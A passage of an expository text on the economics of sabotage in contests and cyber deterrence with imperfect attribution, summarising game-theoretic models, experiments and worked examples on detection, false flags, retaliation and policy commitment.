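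If sabotage costs between 10 and 30, including the expected fine, the leader wants to do what the trailing player does and the trailing player wants to do the opposite, so neither can settle on a predictable choice. At a cost of 12, the only stable pattern is for the leader to sabotage 90% of the time and the trailing player 10%. At a cost of 28, the leader sabotages 10% of the time and the trailing player 90%. Within this range, a heavier fine therefore shifts sabotage from the leader to the trailing player without reducing the total. Above 30, neither player sabotages. Stowe's model uses disqualification, so its figures would differ, but the example shows how a penalty can seem ineffective until it is large enough.

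According to Stowe, an organiser who wants to stop all cheating can save money by checking the trailing player more often than the leader. This need not conflict with Curry and Mongrain's advice to monitor the winner, because Stowe's leader is the player who was ahead beforehand, not necessarily the one who finished first.

The organiser can also check contestants separately or all at once. Gilpatric (2011), in *Cheating in contests*, compared the two in a model where two players choose both effort and cheating. According to Wu and Bayer's summary, checking everyone or no one deters cheating better than checking people at random, and the same holds in Stowe's model. With separate checks, a saboteur may escape while the organiser disqualifies its rival. Joint checks would rule this out, cutting the payoff with promotion in the last row of the earlier table from 41.9 to 32.5, while an honest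 player facing a saboteur would still expect 47.5. This suggests that an investigator who finds damage at one firm should examine both, since the victim may have been sabotaging its rival too.

Stowe cites an experiment by Evans and colleagues (2008) in which contestants reacted more to changes in the chance of an audit than to changes in the size of the penalty, whereas most of these models assume that only the expected penalty matters. The contestants' behaviour was also closer to the theory when the experimenters varied the audits. The experiment was about cheating, but it is the closest evidence here on the effect of detection itself. It suggests that a saboteur would value concealment more than a simple expected-penalty calculation implies.

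Stricter enforcement can increase misconduct. In *Cheating in contests* (2016), a model of doping with the same title as Gilpatric's paper, more regulation can increase doping when drugs are a substitute for legal effort. When the two are complements, regulation always reduces legal effort. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* concludes that an organiser who forbids all misconduct may see more of it than one who tolerates a little. One possible reason is the lack of marginal deterrence, since a contestant who faces disqualification for a minor offence has little reason to avoid a more serious one.

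### Referees who make mistakes

In the models discussed so far, organisers sometimes miss sabotage but never punish innocent contestants. In Duvinage and Jost's *The Role of Referees in Professional Sports Contests* (2019), the referee sometimes misses sabotage, which encourages more of it, and sometimes penalises legitimate play, which discourages effort. Hiring a referee improves the contest only if both errors are rare enough, given the size of the penalty.

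False alarms weaken deterrence because honest players risk punishment too. In the first example, if an honest player has a 10% chance of being wrongly fined 50, the expected payoff from honesty falls by 5. The chance of punishing a real saboteur must then exceed 0.4 instead of 0.3. With disqualification, the threshold rises from 0.21 to 0.29. An investigator who accuses people more freely will catch more saboteurs, but may deter fewer if the accusations fall on the innocent almost as often as on the guilty.

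Duvinage and Jost found that the value of a referee does not depend on how evenly matched the players are, as long as the difference between the players does not affect the referee's errors. A difference in how well they hide sabotage does affect those errors. In their model, the referee also makes an uneven contest less predictable, because mistakes add luck that helps the weaker side. The weaker side may therefore have a reason to oppose better detection, even if it never breaks the rules.

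Mocan's *In-group Favoritism* distinguishes between professional basketball referees' wrong calls and the fouls they missed. Referees who made more wrong calls were less likely to officiate in the playoffs, but missing more fouls did not affect their chances. They favoured their own group in the fouls they missed, but not in the wrong calls that hurt their playoff chances. Similarly, a company investigator whose career suffers only after a false accusation has reason to treat doubtful cases as accidents, which would protect hidden saboteurs even where the company has good tools for gathering evidence.

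### Punishing whoever gave the order

The person who carries out sabotage may be acting for someone else. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in the 1890s the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen to follow his competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders. If only his own salesmen had been fined, the owner would have paid nothing.

Wu and Bayer tested whether it helps to make both a contestant and their manager pay for cheating. In each team, the contestant chose how much effort to make, while the manager made no effort but received a third of the team's winnings. Both said whether they wanted the team to cheat, and a random draw decided whose choice counted. Cheating doubled the effectiveness of the contestant's effort but carried a 25% chance of detection. Two teams divided a prize of 90 according to their effective effort.

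The experiment compared fines of 65 and 55. In some sessions the contestant paid the whole fine, and in others the manager paid a third of it. If the contestant pays the whole fine, the manager has no reason not to cheat. Sharing the fine discourages the manager but reduces the contestant's penalty for cheating, so its overall effect is uncertain. In theory, sharing should cut the cheating rate from 50% to 25% with the higher fine and raise it from 50% to 75% with the lower one.

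The main treatments involved 248 people in Adelaide, each of whom played 20 rounds against the same opposing team. The shares of decisions in favour of cheating were:

| Fine | Who pays | Contestants | Managers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Contestant only | 41.7% | 80.3% | 61.0% |
| 65 | Both | 50.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| 55 | Contestant only | 44.6% | 80.1% | 62.4% |
| 55 | Both | 62.3% | 62.0% | 62.1% |

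Sharing the fine made managers cheat less and contestants cheat more, as expected. It reduced total cheating only with the higher fine, and the evidence for that reduction is modest. In the second half of the experiment, the estimated drop was about 11 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.073, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Theory predicted that sharing the lower fine would increase total cheating, but no increase appeared. Wu and Bayer then ran extra sessions with a fine of 40, where theory predicted that sharing would raise cheating from 50% to 100%, but it rose only from 58% to 63%.

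The managers' incentives in the main treatments were very small. Cheating was worth 5 units to a manager, whose expected share of the fine was about 5.4 in one case and 4.6 in the other. In theory, managers should have switched from never cheating to always cheating over a difference worth about eight Australian cents a round, so it is not surprising that they didn't. The large fall in their cheating once they paid any of the fine is more informative. It suggests that people respond to being held responsible as well as to the exact size of the fine.

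The result should apply to sabotage between two teams in which a boss and a subordinate both influence the decision. It is less informative about secret sabotage, because Wu and Bayer fixed the chance of detection at 25% and, before contestants chose their effort, told each team whether its opponents had cheated. Someone who orders hidden sabotage can also make the order untraceable, in which case joint liability cannot be enforced.

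### Evidence from sport, and what it leaves out

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) used the judo rule change mentioned earlier, which removed the penalty for a fighter's first offence, as a rare field test of a penalty. Offences rose overall. Less qualified fighters committed more of them, and better fighters suffered more of them. Men and women did not differ significantly. In a survey, spectators said the offences made a fight less enjoyable.

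The finding on weaker fighters may reflect that underdogs have less to lose, or simply that they spend more of the fight defending themselves. Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons found that when Spanish football raised the reward for a win, teams already in the lead became more likely to have a player sent off. This does not contradict the finding on fighters, because a team can be ahead in a match without being the stronger side. Neither result shows whether leaders or underdogs are generally more likely to sabotage.

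Both studies also count only offences that officials noticed and decided to call. Judo referees may have become more willing to call a first offence once it carried no penalty, which would explain some of the increase. In British racing, Brown and Chowdhury found more interference between horses in handicap races, where the better horses carry extra weight to even out the chances. Perhaps jockeys obstruct each other more when the race is close. But if stewards watch close races more carefully, recorded interference would rise even if jockeys rode no differently.

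This is a selection problem, meaning that the recorded cases differ systematically from the missing ones. If jockeys commit 100 acts of interference and stewards notice 20% of them, the record shows 20. If the racecourse then installs cameras that deter 40 of those acts and let the stewards notice half of the remaining 60, the record shows 30, a rise of 50% even though interference has fallen by 40%.

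The record also overrepresents careless saboteurs and those who chose an alert victim. Someone who studied only these cases might conclude that saboteurs are usually clumsy and that investigations usually succeed.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by looking for traces of misconduct that do not depend on an accusation. Duggan and Levitt (2002), cited by Stowe, found evidence that sumo wrestlers lost on purpose in return for later favours. In a natural experiment, Nagin and colleagues (2002) showed that a significant share of telephone fundraisers, but not all, cheated in response to the expected penalty. The models above, by contrast, assume that everyone will sabotage if it pays.

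Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter can record every act of sabotage, including those the victim never notices. In an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, participants judged each other's work and marked down their rivals' performance, which weakened the incentive to work. In an ordinary office, a victim might never discover that a rival had done this. The weakness of laboratory experiments is that participants play for small sums and often know the exact chance of detection, which a real saboteur has to guess.

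### Revenge

Where no organiser can punish a saboteur, the victim may do so. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite two laboratory experiments, by Harbring and colleagues (2007) and by Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in which players retaliated against sabotage and the threat of retaliation discouraged it. Vandegrift and Yavas used two-person contests, where there was only one possible culprit, so their experiment is better evidence on revenge than on attribution. The experiment by Harbring and colleagues bears more directly on secrecy, because it tested what happens when players learn who sabotaged them.

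Retaliation can deter sabotage only if players know whom to blame and meet again. In the first example, the saboteur gains 15 from the attack and loses 20 if the victim retaliates in kind in one later contest. To deter the attack, the chance that the victim identifies the saboteur and meets it again has to exceed 0.75, compared with 0.21 for disqualification. If the victim would retaliate in each of the next four contests, a chance of 0.19 is enough, provided the saboteur does not hit back.

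The threat is believable here because retaliation is profitable, costing 5 and bringing in 20. But for the same reason, the victim might have attacked even an honest rival. If both players know which contest is the last, both will sabotage in it, because neither can be punished afterwards. The threat of retaliation then has no force in the second-to-last contest, since each player expects to be sabotaged in the last one regardless, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Retaliation is therefore more useful between rivals who expect to keep meeting and don't know which contest will be the last.

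*Vendettas* (Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, 2014) studied what happens when players can retaliate against retaliation. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, destructive acts can escalate over time until the players reach the worst possible outcome. A calculating player in the example above would see a feud as a waste of 5 per contest, since the two sides' attacks cancel out. The experiment suggests that people do not always stop retaliating when it is wasteful to continue.

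Sabotage may also be revenge on the organiser rather than on a rival. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005) compared low prizes chosen by the organiser with equally low prizes that the organiser had not chosen. Players sabotaged each other more when the organiser had chosen the prizes, apparently to punish the organiser, who benefited from their output. An employer who investigates such sabotage as a dispute between colleagues would miss this motive.

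Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that organisers who want to use the threat of retaliation should make sabotage publicly observable, but should be very careful about allowing retaliation because it can escalate. This advice is hard to combine with the earlier finding that contestants work harder when they do not know who is ahead. An organiser could in principle hide the scores and still reveal the saboteurs, although hidden sabotage makes them difficult to identify. A victim with several rivals may only suspect who is responsible, and retaliating against an innocent rival could start a feud that the real saboteur would welcome.

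## Retaliation when there are several suspects

A firm with three rivals may find evidence of sabotage that fits two of them equally well, and must then decide whether to retaliate against one, both or neither. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this decision with cyberattacks between states in mind. In its model, a saboteur's chance of getting caught also depends on how often the other suspects attack, which the earlier chain of detection, attribution and punishment did not include.

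### Who moves and what the defender sees

One defender faces several potential attackers. At most one of them, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the event, such as which systems failed, where the servers were and how the malicious code was written. Finally, the defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

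One of the possible signals is business as usual, after which the defender never retaliates. Every other signal is at least as likely after an attack as it is when nobody attacks. The defender can make three kinds of error:

- Detection failure means that an attack occurs and the defender sees business as usual, as Iran did while the Stuxnet worm was damaging its centrifuges.
- A false alarm means that the defender perceives an attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
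- Misidentification means that the defender notices an attack and blames the wrong actor. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, someone broke into its military networks through Abu Dhabi. The Defense Department suspected Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

An attacker gains b from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so b measures the gain relative to the harm of retaliation. The defender loses K when it is attacked. It gets back g by retaliating against the guilty party, but retaliating against an innocent one yields g − 1, which is always a loss because g is less than 1. K is larger than g, so even retaliation against the guilty party leaves the defender worse off than if there had been no attack. Each player knows its own b or g, while the others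 know only how likely the different values are.

An attacker with an opportunity should attack if:

b > sum over all signals of [P(signal if it attacks) − P(signal if nobody attacks)] × P(retaliation against it after that signal)

The right-hand side is the increase in the chance of retaliation that the attack causes. Suppose an attack raises the chance of an alarm from 0.1 to 0.7, and the defender retaliates against this attacker after half of all alarms. The attack adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the chance of retaliation, so the attacker attacks if b is above 0.3. Retaliation that a false alarm would have triggered anyway does not deter the attacker.

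The defender should retaliate against a suspect if:

g > 1 − P(suspect is guilty, given the signal)

A defender with a g of 0.25 therefore retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure. It works out how sure it is with Bayes' rule:

P(guilty, given the signal) = P(suspect attacks) × P(signal if it attacks) / P(signal)

Attribution thus depends on both the evidence and how often the defender expects each suspect to attack. According to Baliga and colleagues, earlier writing on cyber deterrence treated attribution as an almost entirely technical problem and left out the defender's expectations.

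### Hiding behind the main suspect

A made-up case shows why the second part matters. The defender notices every attack and has no false alarms, but cannot tell attacker A's attacks from attacker B's. Both attackers' gains, and the defender's g for each suspect, are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A defender who is 50% sure that A is guilty then retaliates against A half the time, because its g for A is above 0.5 half the time. Each attacker faces a 0.5 chance of retaliation after an attack, so each attacks at half of its opportunities.

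Now suppose A's gain from any attack rises by 0.5. In the new equilibrium, A takes 90% of its opportunities to attack and B takes 60%. After an attack, the defender thinks A is guilty with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. B's gains and methods haven't changed, but B attacks more because an attack now carries a 40% risk of retaliation instead of 50%.

B also suffers more often for things it did not do. The chance that an opportunity for A ends in retaliation against B rises from 25% to 36%. This added retaliation doesn't deter B, because B can't stop A's attacks by behaving well.

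In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that if the United States already suspects Russia, for example, then China or even France could hack it, because Americans would probably blame Russia. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that when one player does more of something, the others want to do more of it too.

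The extra suspicion also restrains A. It would use every opportunity if its risk of retaliation were still only 50%, but at the higher risk it uses 90% of them. Baliga and colleagues prove that, when the evidence is equally good for every attacker, naturally more aggressive attackers attack more often, but the gap is smaller than if all faced the same risk. A defender that ignored the quieter suspects would let them attack freely. The US cyber strategy of 2018 concentrated on China and Russia, and Wolitzky told MIT News that focusing on the most likely culprits "could be a big mistake".

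When each player's aggression encourages the others, a model often has several equilibria. In many models of crime waves, for example, a town can have little crime or a lot, because more crime overstretches the police and makes further crime safer. Baliga and colleagues find only one equilibrium in their model, because suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the others.

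In the original made-up case, suppose both attackers doubled their rate and attacked at every opportunity. The defender would still suspect each of them with probability 0.5, so an attack would carry the same risk as before. An attacker with a gain below 0.5 would lose by attacking, so the higher rate could not last.

The general proof uses the same idea. If there were two equilibria, some attacker's attack rate would rise by the largest proportion from one to the other. In the second equilibrium, the defender would be at least as suspicious of that attacker after every signal and would retaliate against it at least as often, so the attacker would have no reason to attack more.

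### Information that always strengthens deterrence

Better information might seem certain to deter attacks, but Baliga and colleagues can prove this only for some improvements. Four always help, or at least never do harm:

- The defender detects more attacks and always identifies the culprits in the new cases correctly. If one country's attacks contain a technical feature that nobody else uses, for example, learning to spot it raises that country's risk without casting doubt on anyone else.
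- The defender misses an attack that it would otherwise have noticed but not traced firmly enough to punish the culprit. After 1998, US officials knew that they could mistake teenagers for Iraq, which could make them slower to respond to a real Iraqi attack. They would have done better not to notice the teenagers at all. The teenagers had escaped retaliation anyway, and each remaining alarm would have been stronger evidence against Iraq.
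- The defender has fewer false alarms. Each alarm is then better evidence of a real attack, and an attack adds more to the chance of an alarm.
- The defender detects more attacks of every kind, while its ability to identify the culprit in a detected case stays the same. The defender's confidence in a suspect's guilt then depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, so doubling the former has the same effect on it as halving the latter.

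These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is. A secret improvement in that information can only help the defender, because attackers do not adjust to it. Baliga and colleagues consider it unrealistic that attackers would know nothing about the defender's information, and expect the same effects when attackers have a rough idea of what the defender can see.

### Detecting more attacks and identifying fewer culprits

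Two other kinds of improvement can lead to more attacks. Baliga and colleagues illustrate one of them with an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In each round, there is a one-third chance that only Israel can attack, a one-third chance that only Saudi Arabia can, and a one-third chance that neither can. Israel's gain from attacking is 1 with probability 4/5 and 1/2 otherwise. Saudi Arabia's is 1 or 1/4 with equal probability. Iran's g is 1/4, so it must be more than 75% sure before it retaliates.

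Iran can see business as usual, an "Israel" signal or a "Saudi" signal. If there is no attack, it always sees business as usual. At first, an Israeli attack produces the "Israel" signal two thirds of the time and goes unnoticed otherwise. A Saudi attack is equally likely to produce the "Israel" signal, produce the "Saudi" signal or go unnoticed.

Iran then learns to notice every Israeli attack. The ones it used to miss now produce the "Saudi" signal. The table follows the consequences over 90 rounds, in which each country has 30 opportunities:

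| Stage | Israeli attacks | Saudi attacks | Chance that Israel is guilty after the "Israel" signal | Chance that Saudi Arabia is guilty after the "Saudi" signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detection | 24 | 15 | 16/21 (76%) | 5/5 (100%) |
| New detection, before anyone reacts | 24 | 15 | 16/21 (76%) | 5/13 (38%) |
| Saudi Arabia reacts | 24 | 30 | 16/26 (62%) | 10/18 (56%) |
| Israel reacts | 30 | 30 | 20/30 (67%) | 10/20 (50%) |

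With the old detection, Iran retaliates after either signal. An Israeli attack brings retaliation with probability 2/3 and a Saudi attack with probability 1/3. Each country therefore attacks only when its gain is 1, which happens in 4/5 of Israel's opportunities and half of Saudi Arabia's.

After the improvement, Israel might well be the attacker when the signal is "Saudi", so Iran stops retaliating after that signal. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. The extra Saudi attacks make the "Israel" signal less reliable, and Iran's confidence after that signal also falls below 75%, so it stops retaliating there too. Israel then also attacks whenever it can, and the number of attacks rises from 39 to 60.

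The full collapse depends partly on the numbers, because at the start Iran was only just confident enough to retaliate after the "Israel" signal. If Iran needed only 60% confidence, it would keep retaliating after that signal, since its confidence would be 62%. Saudi Arabia would still use every opportunity, but Israel's rate would stay at 4/5, for a total of 54 attacks.

AI could cause such a change in information. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attackers would be harder to tell apart if they used the same AI tools, and that an attack carried out mostly by AI would contain fewer clues to the people behind it. Defenders could end up in Iran's position if AI also helped them notice more attacks. But AI may also help investigators find similarities between attacks that humans would miss. Other clues, such as political tensions and the movement of money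 or stolen data, would often remain.

### When a missing clue is reassuring

The other improvement that can backfire is extra evidence about cases in which the defender already retaliates. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States is the defender and North Korea is the only possible attacker. North Korea always has an opportunity to attack and gains 1/3 from doing so. The US has a g of 1/2, so it retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked.

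At first, the only useful signal is an apparent link to North Korean servers. It appears after three quarters of attacks and, as a false alarm, in a quarter of rounds with no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks in 1/4 of rounds. Over 48 rounds that makes 12 attacks, 9 of which show the link, and 36 quiet rounds, 9 of which also show it. When the US sees the link, it is therefore 50% sure that North Korea attacked, so it is willing to retaliate only some of the time, which it does with probability 2/3. An attack raises the probability of the link by 1/2, and so raises the probability of US retaliation by 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. This equals North Korea's gain from attacking, so it is willing to attack in some rounds and not in others.

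The US then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. Investigators find it in a quarter of North Korea's attacks, always in cases where they would have found the server link anyway. If North Korea kept to 12 attacks, 3 would contain the snippet and 6 would show only the link. There would still be 9 false alarms, so when the US saw the link without the snippet, it would be only 40% sure that North Korea was responsible. It would stop retaliating in those cases, because a real attack might well have contained the snippet.

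If the US retaliates only when it sees the snippet, it retaliates after a quarter of attacks. This is too rare to deter North Korea, whose gain from an attack is a third of its loss from retaliation. North Korea attacks more, until it attacks in 1/3 of rounds. Over 48 rounds, that is 16 attacks, of which 4 contain the snippet and 8 show only the link. There are also 8 false alarms, so the US is again 50% sure when it sees only the link, and it now retaliates in those cases with probability 1/3. An attack raises the chance that the US sees only the link by 1/4, from 8 in 32 to 8 in 16, and has a 1/4 chance of showing the snippet. It therefore adds 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/3 to North Korea's risk of retaliation, the same as before.

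The new evidence makes the defender worse off. Before the discovery, the US loses K/4 per round on average, since retaliating when it is exactly 50% sure brings no net gain. Afterwards it loses K/3 but gains 1/24 from retaliating when it is certain. The net loss is larger than before whenever K is above 1/2, which must be true here because K is larger than g.

The harm also depends on how often investigators find the clue. If they find it in a share q of attacks, and the rest of the example stays the same, North Korea attacks with probability:

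1 / [4(1 − q)]

This rises from 1/4 when q is 0 towards 3/8 as q approaches 1/3. Once q passes 1/3, retaliation after the snippet is enough by itself to deter North Korea, and the attacks stop. So a conclusive clue can be worse than none if it turns up only occasionally, but could solve the problem if it turns up often. Baliga and colleagues' warning against seeking too much certainty therefore applies best to clues that investigators seldom find.

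### Planting evidence against someone else

An attacker can also use a false flag, making its attack look like the work of someone else. US officials said that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, did this when it attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of the Sony hack and other operations. The US National Security Agency has also reported that Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

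Baliga and colleagues extend their model to ask whom such an attacker would imitate. For simplicity, they let only one attacker imitate the others. An attacker is better to imitate if it attacks often, if the defender easily detects and identifies its work, and if its methods are easy to copy. Easy identification helps the imitator because it makes the defender trust the evidence more. For example, a defender that usually recognises North Korean attacks correctly will be more confident in blaming North Korea when the evidence seems to show a North Korean attack.

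If an attacker always imitated the same country, the defender would have more reason to doubt that attacks in that country's style were authentic. Suppose North Korea really carries out eight attacks a year and Iran two, and Russia can copy either perfectly. If Russia stages two attacks in North Korea's style, it is responsible for only 2 of the 10 attacks in that style, whereas two staged in Iran's style would be half of the apparently Iranian attacks. With five attacks to disguise, Russia does best to stage four as North Korean and one as Iranian. The defender then assigns a probability of 1/3 to Russia after an attack in either style.

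Russia's choice to frame North Korea for the Olympics attack fits this reasoning. Baliga and colleagues also suggest that North Korean and Iranian activity helped make Russia more aggressive, but the case does not establish that, since nobody knows how often Russia would have attacked without a convenient suspect. The selection problem described earlier also applies, since the records would list a perfect false flag as a North Korean attack.

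False flags also protect genuine attackers by giving them an excuse. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, a network of spying software, to China. They considered the Chinese government a possible culprit but could not rule out that another state was operating from Chinese territory to mislead observers. Because China is such an attractive country to imitate, a Chinese hacker can blame an imitator.

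AI may make imitation easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that someone could instruct an AI system to write scripts in the style of a known hacking group. In the model, attackers should imitate a group more often if that group becomes easier to imitate.

An attacker can also use a false flag to provoke a conflict between others, which is a more dangerous aim than escaping blame. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted to start a war between the US and China would have every reason to make a hack look Chinese. The model leaves this motive out, because in the model an attacker gains nothing when the defender punishes another attacker.

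### Announcing a policy in advance

So far, the defender has chosen its response after seeing the signal. By then the attack is over, so the defender has no reason to count the future attacks that a tough response might prevent. A defender that can commit to a policy beforehand can take that benefit into account. A government could do this by publishing a military doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it, or by giving commanders authority to respond without asking permission.

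Baliga and colleagues show that every attacker attacks less, or at least no more, when the defender can commit. But the best policy may involve less retaliation after some signals. In their example, one attacker has an opportunity in half of all rounds. Its gain is 1/4 or 1, with equal probability, and an attack costs the defender 1. The defender's g is 1/5 or 3/5, also with equal probability. The signals have these probabilities:

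| | Business as usual | Ambiguous signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Attack | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The ambiguous signal is no more likely after an attack than without one, so retaliating after it cannot deter anyone. Without commitment, the defender still retaliates after this signal whenever its g is 3/5, because attacks are so common that the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty. The defender also retaliates after half of the strong signals. Attacking therefore raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by only (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6, so the attacker attacks at every opportunity.

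With commitment, the defender ignores the ambiguous signal and retaliates after three quarters of the strong ones. The added risk becomes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, just enough to deter an attacker with a gain of 1/4. Over 96 rounds, the results are:

| | Attacks | Retaliations | Retaliations against an innocent party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 48 | 32 | 12 |
| With commitment | 24 | 18 | 9 |

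The defender halves the number of attacks while retaliating less often, and its average loss per round falls from about 0.43 to 0.26. But this commitment is hard to keep, because when its g is only 1/5, the policy requires it to retaliate after half of the strong signals, even though the suspect is only 50% likely to be guilty and the defender would prefer to do nothing.

The added value of a tougher policy towards one suspect after a given signal is roughly the product of three quantities:

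(how likely the suspect is to be close to indifferent about attacking) × (how much an attack raises the chance of the signal) × (how much an attack costs the defender)

This product doesn't include the suspect's overall aggressiveness. Extra threats are better aimed at an enemy that is easy to identify and nearly indifferent about whether to attack than at one that will attack whatever happens. Baliga and colleagues use this point to criticise the US strategy of concentrating on Russia and China.

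They also criticise a proposal by Clarke and Knake (2010) to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. The location of a server is often weak evidence, as the Abu Dhabi case showed. A tough policy that deters most real attacks also raises the share of false alarms among the remaining signals, so retaliating on weak evidence hits innocent parties more often. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* summarises the three researchers' advice as retaliating aggressively when the culprit is clear and showing forbearance when it is not.

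A defender with weak evidence may also be tempted to choose a milder response. Suppose the defender is 60% sure of a suspect. A military strike would bring a benefit of 0.5 and a loss of 1 if the suspect were innocent, for an expected net gain of 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1. A small cyberattack would bring a benefit of 0.3 and a loss of only 0.2 if the suspect were innocent, for an expected net gain of 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22. The defender chooses the cyberattack, but if it does a fifth as much damage, the attacker has much less to fear. Access to a milder weapon can therefore weaken deterrence, and the defender may benefit from ruling it out beforehand. Adding a weapon that does more damage than any existing one never weakens deterrence in the model. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out wider dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

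### When the suspects are rivals in a race

The model's examples are military, but parts of it also apply to contests. The attack probabilities can stand for amounts of sabotage, provided that the chance of each signal rises in proportion to the amount, much as the punishment probability did in the earlier worked example. But Baliga and colleagues assume that one attacker's payoff does not depend on whether another attacks or suffers retaliation. That assumption fails in a race, where damage to the leader helps every other competitor.

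If there are only two competitors and only one can sabotage the other, the results for a single attacker should carry over, because there is no third competitor to help. The absence of a clue can still reassure the victim, and a policy announced in advance can work better than one chosen afterwards. An attacker can hide behind another suspect or use a false flag only if there are at least three competitors, or an outsider whom the victim could plausibly blame.

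Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of winning a prize, and rivals A and B have 20% each. If A sabotages the leader and cuts its chance to 30%, A and B each rise to 35%, so A gets only half of the benefit. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because rivals share the benefit in this way. A larger field therefore makes sabotage less rewarding, but Baliga and colleagues' results indicate that more suspects can also make it harder to trace. Neither model shows which effect is stronger.

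Sharing the gain does not by itself invalidate the model. If each act of sabotage, by A or B, were worth 15 to A regardless of what the other did, A would benefit from B's sabotage whether or not it attacked too. A's decision would still depend only on the 15 from its own attack and its own risk, so the equations would stay the same, with a smaller b.

The result for states can reverse when a second attack achieves less than the first. Suppose the second attack cuts the leader's chance only from 30% to 20%, so each rival gains another 5. Sabotage costs 7, and a rival that is the only likely culprit faces an expected penalty of 4. If B stays honest, A gains 15 − 7 − 4 = 4 by attacking. If B attacks and takes all the blame, A can attack without risking punishment, but its payoff is 5 − 7 = −2. B's aggression therefore makes A less aggressive. Because B's attack reduces A's benefit from sabotage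 from 15 to 5, the cover it provides would outweigh that loss only if it saved A more than 10 in expected penalties.

This example also has more than one equilibrium. Either A or B may sabotage the leader while the other holds back and benefits. The proof of a single equilibrium relies on doubling every attack rate changing neither how suspect each attacker is nor the value of an attack. In a race, the value of an attack may fall as the rate rises, so the proof doesn't apply.

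Retaliation against the wrong competitor has the opposite effect. Suppose A sabotages the leader, and the leader blames B and retaliates, cutting B's chance from 35% to 15%. If A and the leader share the 20 points equally, A's chance rises from 35% to 45%. A has then gained 25 points in total instead of 15 and escaped punishment. This strengthens the motive both to let another suspect take the blame and to plant evidence. A state that only wants to avoid blame imitates the most believable culprit, but a competitor may prefer to frame its strongest remaining rival, even if the story is less convincing.

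The leader also gained 10 points in this example by punishing an innocent rival. If it loses less than that by retaliating, it has a reason to retaliate whether or not B is guilty, which the model for states rules out. A rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to behave well. The defender's rule therefore applies to a race only if the victim loses more by punishing an innocent rival than it gains by weakening a competitor. A court, a league or the prospect of a feud might ensure this.

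Motive is also a weaker clue in a race. The strongest player is usually everyone's main target, both in the models that Chowdhury and Gürtler survey and in the experiments described earlier, so motive does little to show which rival attacked the leader. The rivals may differ mainly in how much they stood to gain, which would make the runner-up an obvious suspect and help the others avoid blame.

Under all these changes, if evidence cannot distinguish two rivals, more frequent sabotage by one should still make the other less suspect. Fewer false alarms and more accurate identification should also still raise a saboteur's risk if everyone else behaves as before. But such improvements have not been proven to reduce sabotage by every competitor, or even in total. In the example with two equilibria, suppose A attacks the leader while B holds back, and better evidence then deters A. B's gain from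 sabotage rises from 5 to 15, so B may take A's place unless the same evidence also makes B easy to identify.

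## Why a victim that knows the culprit may not punish it

A victim can be sure who attacked it and still do nothing. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. When China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan to force the release of a fishing-boat captain, Japan did not accuse China directly. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes both cases and models the victim's decision to act. The earlier three-step calculation simply assumed a 50% chance that the victim would act.

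### The blame game

The model has an attacker, A, and a victim, B. If A attacks, it gains G and B suffers a loss. B then decides whether to blame A, where blame can mean anything from a public accusation to a counterattack.

Blaming a vulnerable attacker, A, causes it a loss of l and gives the victim, B, a gain of g. A may be vulnerable because it is open to a counterattack, for example, or because it could not withstand the scandal. If A is invulnerable, blame does it no harm and leaves B worse off. After North Korea hacked Sony, the United States had no comparable target there to attack in return, and a government that accuses someone without following through can look weak.

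The victim, B, is knowledgeable if it can tell whether blame would hurt the culprit, A. B does not count as knowledgeable if it has identified A but can't judge this, or can't convince anyone else. It then has to rely on v, its estimate of the probability that A is vulnerable. A doesn't know whether B is knowledgeable, so it relies on k, its estimate of the probability that B is.

A victim also loses by staying silent, because the public may ask why its government let an attacker get away with it. The loss is N for a knowledgeable victim and a smaller amount, n, for any other victim. A victim that blames an invulnerable attacker loses c if it is knowledgeable and a larger amount, C, if it is not, because it then made the accusation on little evidence.

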